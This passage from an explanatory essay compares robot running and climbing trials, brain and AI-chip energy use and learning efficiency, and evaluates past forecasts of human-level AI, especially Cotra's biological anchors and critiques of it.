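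CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported time penalties for replacing a robot and, apparently, for changing a battery anywhere except at a supply station. In 2026, a judge in a golf cart followed each robot and recorded its battery changes, rule violations and penalties, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). The winning time therefore shows how fast a robot can cover the distance with support, whereas Ranger covered 65 kilometres on one charge.

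The organisers counted more than ten types of terrain on the course, including slopes, curves and narrow sections. Li (2026), in *从能跑能跳到能干活,2026机器人半马释放产业升级信号*, adds manhole covers and changes between hard and soft surfaces. But the course was still a city road, and barriers or strips of greenery separated the robots from the human runners. Beijing Municipal Government (2025) announced before the race that each team would have an assistant to help map the course.

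A robot with a map and a lane to itself doesn't have to work out where the road goes or predict what people will do. Fern compares this to early self-driving cars that could only stay in their lane. He thinks a more interesting test would be for a robot to get through a crowded market it had never seen without hitting anyone. Running on the road also didn't test most of what Burden and colleagues mean by robustness, such as coping with mud, snow, rubble, heavy loads and injured legs.

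### Results on rougher ground

The World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, give a rough idea of how much obstacles slow robots down. The robot Tien Kung Omni won a 400-metre final on a flat track in 45.66 seconds (Global Times, *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'*, 2026). *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that the same team won the 400-metre obstacle race the next day in 4 minutes and 11.44 seconds, about 5.5 times as long as the winning time on the flat track.

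Hurdles slow human athletes much less. Wayde van Niekerk ran 400 metres in 43.03 seconds in 2016, and Karsten Warholm ran the 400-metre hurdles in 45.94 in 2021, only 7% slower. The comparison is loose, because hurdles are identical and evenly spaced while the robots' course was more varied. But a factor of 5.5 is large enough to suggest that these robots are much further behind people on obstacles than on a track.

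Guo Yijie, who leads development of the robot, told Zhang and Chen that the hardest part of the obstacle race was controlling the whole body in response to what the robot perceives. The team trains its robots on recordings of human movement and teaches them to get up quickly, because falls are normal in competition. Quick recovery is a form of robustness, but an animal that fell as often would soon injure itself or be caught by a predator.

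Tien Kung Omni's running style in the flat race illustrates the trade-offs that Burden and colleagues describe. Engineers had planned for the robot to swing its arms like a person, but training in simulation produced a gait with its hands high in front of its face. Its developers explained that fast arm swings would have overheated the shoulder joints and used too much energy for the robot to finish 400 metres. Trial and error had found a way to balance speed, heat and energy that the engineers hadn't thought of, without needing millions of generations or a list of every possible gait.

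Robots have also started to compete outside stadiums. The 2026 half marathon had a companion event with 17 simulated emergency-rescue challenges, including getting through rubble, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Marathon Ahead* (2026). The most demanding public trial so far took place on Mount Taishan in eastern China, where nearly 90 two-legged and four-legged robots attempted a climb of more than 3,000 uneven stone steps. Thompson's *Robots smash grueling 3,100-step mountain climb in a world first* (2026) describes the event as a lesson in training as well as a show.

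A long, irregular staircase tests balance and endurance far better than a road does, but it's still a fixed route that people built for feet, and a robot can expect another step after each one. Wild animals run over unprepared ground, and according to Burden and colleagues, bumps taller than the animal don't slow it down.

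## Brains and chips compared: energy, speed and learning

Aircraft flew long before they could fly on as little energy as birds, so it is also worth separating efficiency from ability when comparing brains and chips. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single Nvidia B200 chip uses 1,000. Whether the brain is more efficient depends on how much work each does with its power, which is much harder to measure than the power itself.

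### How a brain computes on 20 watts

A neuron receives signals from thousands of others through junctions called synapses. Each signal pushes the neuron's voltage up or down by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels along its output fibre to other neurons. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of synapses.

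Neurons are extremely slow by electronic standards. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts their maximum firing rate at about 1,000 spikes a second and their fastest signals at about 100 metres a second, both roughly a million times slower than in a chip. Most neurons fire far below the maximum. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, gives an average of about 0.7 spikes a second.

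The brain's energy supply limits how often its neurons fire. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites an estimate that neurons averaging 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

The brain makes up for slow neurons by having about 86 billion of them, with 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses that can all work at once. It also needs few sequential steps. People recognise complicated scenes in a tenth of a second to a second, and Cannell allows about 10 milliseconds per step, so recognition takes at most about 100 steps. A chip running at 2 billion clock cycles a second completes 200 million cycles in a tenth of a second.

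Synapses also save energy by combining memory with computation. Each one stores a strength and applies it to passing signals, so the brain never has to fetch it from somewhere else. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain stores between 59 and 590 terabytes this way, at 4.7 bits per synapse.

### Where an AI chip's energy goes

An AI chip also performs many operations at once, but it keeps most of its data away from the circuits that do arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory beside the processor and less than a tenth of a gigabyte of fast memory inside it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For every token, the chip has to bring in the model's weights, the numbers that correspond to synapse strengths.

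A model with 35 billion 16-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes a second, so fetching the weights once takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.07 milliseconds. A chip serving one user would therefore spend about 300 times as long fetching weights as using them.

Companies get round this by batching, which means serving many users together so that each weight, once fetched, helps to produce a token for all of them. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, give a formula for the data that a chip moves per token:

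data per token = W/B + c(L + 1)

W is the size of the weights, B is the number of users in the batch, L is the number of tokens so far in a user's conversation, and c is the data stored for each of those tokens. With 100 users, the 70 gigabytes of weights come to 0.7 gigabytes per user. The stored data per user doesn't shrink as the batch grows, because every conversation has its own history. From these two quantities and the time taken, Niu and colleagues estimated the energy per token to within 4% of their measurements.

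Chips waste a lot of energy when they don't batch requests. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran seven model set-ups on eight H100s with one request at a time. Compared with a full load, output fell 11-fold but power fell by only a third, so each token took about 6.6 times as much energy.

The problem would be much worse in a network as large as the brain. Cannell calculates that moving 10<sup>15</sup> bits of weights three centimetres across a circuit board takes about 3,000 joules, so doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain sends only the neurons' signals over such distances, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of these than there are connections.

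### Estimates of the brain's computing rate

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does. The most common method counts spikes arriving at synapses:

10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s

The simplest assumption is one FLOP per spike, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. In real synapses, the channels that let charge into the neuron open and close gradually, and one earlier estimate allows 40 FLOP per spike to model this. Modeling when neurons fire and how they learn takes further computation. Carlsmith's full range therefore extends to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, a hundred times the top of the simple estimate.

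Kurzweil assumes 200 calculations per second for every connection, which is at least 200 times the firing rate that Carlsmith considers realistic. Using Carlsmith's rates would lower Kurzweil's estimate from 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> to between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> is also within Carlsmith's range.

Landauer's limit gives a rough upper bound: at body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. Carlsmith thinks 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10% chance that doing so needs more than 10<sup>21</sup>. These are one person's judgements, and neuroscientists have no consensus. Published estimates for simulating a brain go as high as 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP/s, if the simulation has to follow single molecules.

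The range is too wide to show whether brains or chips do more computing per joule. The B200 performs about 2.25 × 10<sup>12</sup> 16-bit operations per joule.

| Brain's computing rate (FLOP/s) | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Efficiency compared with a B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | about a fifth |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 22 times |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2,200 times |

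A single B200 already exceeds Carlsmith's central figure of 10<sup>15</sup> for raw speed, but chips fall far short of the brain in memory. Of the 170 AI processors and systems that Olin-Ammentorp compared, the largest held 288 gigabytes, and the brain's synapses store 200 to 2,000 times as much. Matching the brain's memory would therefore take hundreds or thousands of chips, even if one is fast enough.

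### Loeb's moving target

Gerald Loeb, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, thinks that such comparisons underestimate the brain. In *Why we needn’t fear the “singularity”* (2015), he accepts that chips will soon have as many transistors as the brain has neurons, but points out that a neuron does vastly more than a transistor or a logic gate. He compares AI to space travel. Rockets improved quickly, but astronomers' estimates of the size of the universe grew faster. In the same way, he expects neuroscientists to keep finding new complexity in the brain, so engineers will have more to match even as their machines improve.

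Loeb is clearly right that counting transistors is a poor way to compare chips with brains. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, nearly as many as the brain has neurons, but we can infer almost nothing from that about what the chip can do. Carlsmith, however, counts synapses, which already accounts for the thousands of connections each neuron has, and the upper part of his range allows for more complexity.

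Some of Carlsmith's own evidence supports Loeb. Biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe every part of it, but the methods didn't give a useful account of how it processed information.

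The main reply is that a machine doesn't have to copy every detail. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has only a steel one to study. They can work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel. That many would be enough, although a better design might need fewer. He also argues that what happens inside a neuron matters to the brain's work only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest. Researchers don't yet know how simple such a model can be.

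Language models have since provided stronger evidence. They consist of simple artificial neurons, the kind Loeb calls "1950s style", yet in September 2026 one of them solved nearly all the problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath. Discoveries about real neurons didn't make those problems any harder for the model. Loeb's objection is more persuasive for abilities that machines still lack, because nobody knows which features of the brain those abilities need. Loeb himself expected simple networks to make whole professions obsolete.

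### Energy per word and per answer

Comparing the energy used by a FLOP and a synaptic operation can mislead, because they are different kinds of operation. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the report on a debate about Cannell's essay, points out that a person may take several minutes to multiply two long decimals. By that measure, a brain does less than 0.01 FLOP/s. A fairer test is to give brains and machines the same task.

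Olin-Ammentorp compares the energy that people and language models use per word. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. This figure includes the whole brain's power because a person can't switch off sight or balance while talking. For machines, he took published measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia H100 and B200 chips and assumed two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people.

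Assuming two tokens per word puts the models at a disadvantage, at least in English. The table below uses the ratio from *Photons = Tokens* (2026), which is 0.75 words per token, or about 1.3 tokens per word. The figure for a large model under normal conditions comes from *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which calculates energy from the number of parameters. The figures for one user at a time come from Yang and Armour's measurements.

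| Speaker or writer | Joules per word |
|---|---|
| Person talking, brain only | 6 |
| Person talking, whole body at 100 watts | 30 |
| Model with 120 billion parameters | 0.5 |
| Model using 12 billion parameters per token, one user at a time | 13 |
| Model with 70 billion parameters, one user at a time | 44 |

The models are therefore much more energy-efficient than the brain when many users share a chip, and less efficient when they don't. The figures for models cover only the chips. At Google, the rest of the computer and the data centre bring the total to about 1.7 times the energy of the active chips, which isn't enough to change the result.

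A word is a poor unit of work because some words take much more energy to produce than others. Someone who takes two hours to write 1,000 careful words uses 144 joules of brain energy on each, 24 times as much as in conversation. Many models also write long chains of reasoning that the user never sees. Yang and Armour found that turning reasoning on increased energy use 3.7-fold on average, and that tokens late in a long answer took two to five times as much energy as early ones.

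Their measurements of energy per correct answer avoid both problems. They tested 86 models with public weights, and one of the tests was the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Among set-ups that got at least 80% of the problems right, a correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours. A human contestant has three hours for 15 problems, during which a brain uses 60 watt-hours. A student who solves 12 of them uses 5 watt-hours per correct answer, which is within the range for machines.

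Again with full batches, the most efficient model used less than a third of the student's energy and the least efficient used ten times as much. If working on one request at a time multiplied the best model's energy use by 6.6, as it did on the H100s, the model would need about 10 watt-hours, twice what the student used. So the brain is no longer clearly more energy-efficient at this kind of work, but it probably still is when a machine has to do one task at a time, as a robot on its own battery would.

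Yang and Armour also found that models with similar scores could differ 27-fold in energy use, so a lot of energy could still be saved without better chips.

Even a large energy disadvantage need not delay brain parity by much. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would need 20 kilowatts, which costs $4 an hour at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a price many employers would pay. As Kokotajlo argued, engineers don't face the pressures that made brains economical.

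### Whether the brain is near physical limits

On Olin-Ammentorp's figures, each synaptic operation uses about 10 million to 100 million times the energy of erasing one bit at Landauer's limit. Cannell argues that, despite this apparent room for improvement, the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best possible energy efficiency for its size.

To guard against errors, he allows up to one electronvolt per bit, about 50 times Landauer's limit. The most detailed reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, argues that a circuit needs this energy to hold the bit but can in principle recover most of it when erasing the bit, instead of losing it all as heat.

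Cannell also points out that synapses are analogue. To multiply with roughly the precision of 8-bit numbers, a synapse needs about 100,000 charged particles, which takes about 6,000 electronvolts of energy. With fewer particles, random variation would swamp the signal. The reply is that physics doesn't require multiplication to be analogue, and that a digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less.

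The longest argument was about wires. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses energy to copy a bit to the next. His model predicts that moving a bit one millimetre takes 10 to 100 femtojoules (million-billionths of a joule), which agrees well with real chips. But the physicist Steven Byrnes, one of three winners of a prize for the best technical contributions, objected that the voltage in a short wire rises along its whole length at once, so tiles don't copy bits to one another or use energy doing so.

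Another contributor, spxtr, tested the model against the manufacturer's figures for a 100-metre coaxial cable and calculated a loss of about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times lower than Cannell's minimum. This shows that Cannell's minimum is not a law of physics, and that chips use more energy for engineering reasons. It doesn't show that engineers could build chips this efficient, because the cable is far too thick to fit on a chip.

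Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which erase information as they work, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he called his assessment a layman's. The broad claim about physical limits therefore fails, but the narrower engineering forecast, that ordinary chips will not become vastly more efficient than brains, could still be right.

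Cannell thinks that how efficient brains are affects what will happen around the time chips match them. If brains are a million times less efficient than they could be, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching them. If brains are close to the limit, chips will have little room left to improve by the time they match them. Even so, he estimated that about 1,000 graphics chips could run 1,000 brain-sized agents on a kilowatt each or less, if we knew how the brain works. His argument that the brain is efficient is not a reason to think machines can't do what it does.

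### Words people meet and words models train on

People have a much clearer lead over machines in learning from little data. A person speaks about 16,000 words a day, according to *Photons = Tokens*. Someone who hears that many would hear about 120 million by the age of 20, and reading might bring the total to 200 million. Cannell gives a much higher figure, 10 billion for an older person, but it assumes five words a second, day and night, for 64 years.

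Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or 27 trillion words. That is about 135,000 times as many words as a 20-year-old has encountered.

The gap looks smaller if we count everything that people see, hear and touch. Cannell estimates that a lifetime of experience comes to about 10<sup>15</sup> bits after compression. At his figure of 10 bits per word, Qwen3's training text comes to less than a third of that. However, people born blind still learn to talk and reason well, so most of the visual data can't be essential. The comparison is also unfair to the models because they learn dozens of languages and far more facts than any person knows.

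Board games give a cleaner comparison because most of what a player needs to learn is in the game. Cannell estimates that a professional Go player plays about 40,000 games in ten years of training. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself Go, played 4.9 million. That is about 120 times as many.

Cannell claims that its successor AlphaZero matched human champions after only 40,000 games, but he seems to have made an arithmetic error. He describes 100,000 rounds of training on 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million positions, not the 4 million he gives. At his figure of 100 positions per game, that is 4 million games, so the gap of roughly a hundredfold remains.

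Machines have closed the gap in some simpler games. EfficientZero learned to play Atari video games at a human level from two hours of play. It learned to predict what would happen next and then practised on a huge number of imagined situations, using extra computing to make up for scarce data.

Researchers are trying to make the same trade with text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University trained language models on only 200 million tokens, close to the number of words a person meets while growing up. They went over the text many times, used larger models with stronger safeguards against memorising it, and combined the predictions of several models. They estimated that with unlimited computing, this approach would match the standard method trained on about five times as much data. That is a little over two doublings, while the gap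 between the amount of text used to train Qwen3 and the amount a 20-year-old has met is about 17 doublings.

In a review revised in February 2026, Olin-Ammentorp suggests one reason the rest of the gap is hard to close. The brain changes mainly the synapses involved in an experience and can use what it learned immediately. Engineers still have no equally effective way to select which of a large language model's weights to update, so they normally train all of them on all the data.

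This also means that training takes a lot of energy. He estimates that 25 years of human life at 100 watts uses about 22 megawatt-hours, as much as training a model with 10 billion parameters. A training run that draws 100 megawatts for three months uses as much energy as 10,000 people do in 25 years. But engineers can copy a trained model as often as they like, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. If the copies do the work of more than 10,000 people, training the model takes less energy per worker than raising a person does.

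### Whether to count evolution as training

Evolution gives a newborn's brain its layout, its instincts and the rules by which it learns, while engineers start a language model from random weights. It may therefore seem fair to count hundreds of millions of years of ancestors' lives as part of the brain's training data, which would make people look like very slow learners.

The human genome is too small to specify the strength of each synapse. It has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, while the brain's synapses store about 80,000 to 800,000 times as much. Most of the information in the synapses has to come from experience or chance. Evolution therefore passes on something more like the program that sets up and trains a network than like the trained weights.

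Engineers have done a similar search. Before anyone trained Qwen3, thousands of researchers had spent decades trying out network designs and training methods, most of which failed. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens don't include those experiments. A comparison of brains and models that includes evolution's failures should also include the researchers' failures.

Evolution's search is therefore relevant to how hard it is to design a good learner, but it shouldn't be counted as part of the experience the finished learner needs. It also can't have supplied the missing text, because people have been writing for only about 5,000 years, or some 200 generations, which is too few for most helpful gene variants to spread.

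## Forecasts of when machines match brains

Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when machines will match brains since at least 1988. Some of the predicted dates have passed, so we can check those forecasts.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and Potter

In his first forecast, in 1988, Moravec estimated that a brain does 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In 2008 computers reached the speed he had projected, but nobody had a program that could use it to do what a person does.

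| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | Human-level AI by 2010 | Hardware two years early, no human-level AI |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | Cheap enough hardware in the 2020s | $1,000 bought up to about 10<sup>14</sup> by the end of 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | $1,000 buys one brain by about 2023 | About a hundredth of that by the end of 2025 |

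Moravec's second hardware forecast was about right, if we count a 16-bit operation on an AI chip as an instruction. Kurzweil's was too early, although prices stayed fairly close to his trend at first. According to AI Impacts, computing per dollar rose tenfold every four years between 2000 and 2014, or doubled about every 1.2 years, close to the one year he had reported. The doubling time for AI chips is now about 1.7 years.

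His forecast of when cheap hardware would match a brain depends as much on his estimate for the brain as on his price trend. With the firing rates that Carlsmith considers realistic, Kurzweil's own method gives 10<sup>14</sup> or less, and $1,000 already buys roughly that much. So we can't say whether the forecast was wrong without deciding how much computing a brain does.

Moravec's 1988 forecast failed for a different reason. He compared a brain with the computer that would run a finished AI program. Modern AI programs also have to learn, and training a neural network takes far more computing than running it.

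Steve Potter is at the other extreme, putting a convincing robot butler more than a hundred years away. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Steve Potter* (2015), he expected neuroscience to help AI a lot, but guessed that only about 20 of the 30,000 people who attend neuroscience's main conference wanted to build human-level AI. He also thought progress could be far faster if funding agencies changed their priorities.

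It is too early to judge Potter's forecast for the 22nd century. His butler needs to talk like a person as well as move like one, and ten years after Potter spoke, chatbots could already pass for people in short text conversations. That progress owed little to new discoveries about the brain. Physical work in an unfamiliar house is still much harder for machines, so the butler may take far longer to develop than the chatbots did.

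### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt to include training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such software might not need to match people at every task, so the target is slightly easier than full brain parity.

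A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that a forecaster uses to estimate how much computing human-level AI needs. Once we have that estimate, the rest is a matter of growth. If growth is steady,

years to wait = log(computing required / computing available) / log(yearly growth factor)

Available computing here means effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. It grows when chips get cheaper, when companies spend more and when researchers find better methods. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that Cotra's model uses a logistic curve for each of these three sources of growth, so all of them eventually level off.

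To find the computing required, Cotra started with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a brain. She raised this to 10<sup>16</sup> for a machine, partly because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. Training then takes

FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The number of seconds per example is the most uncertain part. It depends on how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A next-word prediction can be checked immediately, but it might take years to tell whether a model has learned to run a company well. Cotra calls this length of time the effective horizon, which is different from METR's time horizon. She considered short horizons (typically about 30 seconds), medium ones (about nine hours) and long ones (about a year), and added three anchors that use other biological quantities.

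| Anchor | Typical computing required (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Human genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| More than any anchor | | 10% |

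These figures are based on 2020 algorithms. The fastest supercomputer that year performed about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, so the medium-horizon run would have taken it about 10 billion years.

The lifetime anchor multiplies a brain's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s by the billion seconds (32 years) it takes a person to become fully productive, which gives 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is only about ten times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Cotra reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some rich company would probably have built transformative AI already, so she raised the estimate a thousandfold and still gave it little weight.

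The genome anchor assumes that a model needs only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a compact model quickly, but thought the genome might indicate how much of a model's training has to involve long tasks.

Combining all of this gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2052.

### The evolution anchor

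The highest anchor estimates how much computing all animal brains have done since the first neurons. Cotra's calculation has two parts:

- Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds.
- At any moment there are about 10<sup>21</sup> nematodes (tiny worms), each doing about 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s, for a total of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s.

Multiplying the two gives 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, mistakenly gives 10<sup>45</sup>.

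The estimate counts only worms because animals with very small nervous systems have been numerous throughout those 600 million years. People now do about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s between them, nearly as much as the nematodes, but there have been billions of people for only a tiny part of that time.

The anchor measures the parallel search, so it is the most direct way to put the parallel-search argument into a forecast. If engineers could do no better than repeat evolution's search, they would need about as much computing as the anchor estimates. Cotra gives several reasons to think they would need much less. The number of worms depends on how much food there is, and evolution might have produced brains with far fewer worms. Survival is also a very noisy test of a design, whereas engineers can directly test the abilities they want.

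AI's record supports her. AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft II at a professional level in 2019, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. By Cotra's estimate, the world's animal brains together do that much computing in a hundredth of a second. If engineers needed as much computing as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Language models trained on a tiny fraction of evolution's 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP now solve research-level mathematics.

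The anchor could still be too low, because it counts the computing done by brains but not the computing needed to simulate the world they lived in. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* raises this objection, and a reply there suggests that very long training in fairly simple games might be enough. As a rough calculation, if simulating the environment took 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s per worm, the total would only double. If it took 10<sup>8</sup>, which is still very little for a realistic simulation of soil, water and other animals, the total would rise to 10<sup>45</sup>.

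Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* uses the high anchors to limit how late a forecast can reasonably be. On Cotra's projections, by 2100 someone could afford as many computations as all animals in history have done. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AI by that year at two thirds and had trouble understanding anyone who put it below one third. He accepted that computing might not be the main obstacle, but thought 80 years was a long time to overcome others.

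### Observers always find that evolution succeeded

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a deeper problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Any estimate based on evolution's record relies on the one planet where we know intelligence evolved, and we could not have found ourselves on a planet where it didn't.

Whether intelligence evolves on every planet with animals or on only one in a billion, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it evolved. Our own existence therefore gives us little reason to think it evolves on every such planet rather than one in a billion. If it evolves on only one in a billion, a typical search of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP fails, and engineers who repeated evolution blindly would need about 10<sup>50</sup> FLOP on average to succeed.

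Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that avoids this problem. Octopuses and crows, for example, evolved impressive problem-solving abilities separately from our own ancestors. We would exist whether or not they had, so their success is evidence that those abilities aren't extremely improbable. It is weaker evidence about the last steps to human intelligence, which no other lineage has taken. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a probabilistic version of the argument from evolution still largely holds.

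Because of this objection, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP isn't a strict upper bound. Cotra's 10% chance that more is needed has to cover the possibility that evolution had worse luck on other planets, as well as everything else that might make the anchor too low. But the objection applies mainly to engineers who repeat evolution's search, and much less to those who start with methods that already work.

### Why the forecast was too slow

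By 2026, Cotra's date seemed too late to most people who follow AI closely. The retrospective in Astral Codex Ten attributes this mainly to one number, based on John Crox's comparison of Cotra's forecast and Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it with data collected by Epoch AI.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Estimated from data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
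| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time to grow by twelve orders of magnitude | 22 years | 12 years |

The medium-horizon anchor is roughly twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Closing that gap from 2020 would take until about 2042 at the first rate and 2032 at the second. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference between the two rates, measured in doublings. Most of the rest comes from companies lengthening their training runs, which the forecasts had left out.

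Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, because image recognition gives researchers a simple test to aim at, which makes programs easier to improve.

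Her forecast would still have been too slow without that adjustment. Halving every 16 months means 1.7-fold growth a year, which would have raised her total to about 4.7-fold and cut the wait from 22 years to 18. The choice of task was a larger problem, because later research found that measured progress in algorithms can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 program had become easy.

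No single number captures how much algorithms have improved, so effective compute is less well defined than a count of FLOP. For example, Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra, compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing. But the old software couldn't play at the level of 2015 with any realistic amount of computing, so at that level the gain from better software was vastly larger than 50-fold.

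The 12-year figure also assumes that growth continues at the recent rate. Training runs would have to be about three million times as large as GPT-3's by 2032, and companies may run short of money or electricity before then. Slower growth from now on would delay the date, but only a severe slowdown would make it as late as Cotra's original forecast.

### Whether the method was at fault

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that computing power is no better a guide, since AI may differ from the brain as much in how it uses computing power as in how it uses electricity.

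Karnofsky replied that he would take watts seriously if AI got steadily better as it used more of them and reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power. He thought computing did seem to follow that pattern, so it was a reasonable quantity to measure. Later results have mostly supported him on this, because models trained with more effective compute have kept getting better.

Yudkowsky's second objection was that researchers would reach human-level AI by methods nobody had yet thought of, which a steady rate of improvement can't represent. He tested Cotra's assumption by applying it to the past. It seemed to imply that the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing. He found this absurd, and the chess comparison suggests he was right.

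Carl Shulman answered that new methods usually appear once researchers have enough computing power to try them. If so, a forecaster can extend the trend in computing power without knowing which methods will come next. Cotra's approach could then work reasonably well even though old methods can't simply be scaled up.

The blogger nostalgebraist had a simpler complaint, that Cotra's long report mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing grows enough, even repeating evolution eventually becomes affordable. He also made a brief point that turned out to be more important, that readers should be especially careful with the estimate for algorithms because Cotra had done little research on it and relied on a single paper.

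Alexander partly defends Cotra. He argues that she was roughly right about chip prices and spending, and that correcting only her figure for algorithms would have brought her date close to what people now expect. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, the result was 2030. Removing every anchor except the medium horizon, including the stranger ones, barely changes the forecast. Alexander also thinks that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. But he accepts that Cotra was overconfident, since her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

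One answer to this defence is that 2030 hasn't happened yet, so the corrected model has so far only been shown to agree with current opinion. When a model has several uncertain inputs, somebody can often change one of them afterwards to produce the date people now believe. It also doesn't help much that the high and low anchors cancel out. Averaging reduces error when methods make independent mistakes about the same quantity, but Cotra's anchors are rival theories of what AI needs, and all of them could be wrong in the same direction.

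Reasoning models are another difficulty. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from training it to reason and letting it work longer on each question. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as a new paradigm. But the gain was large and came from something Cotra's model didn't measure, which is close to what Yudkowsky had warned about.

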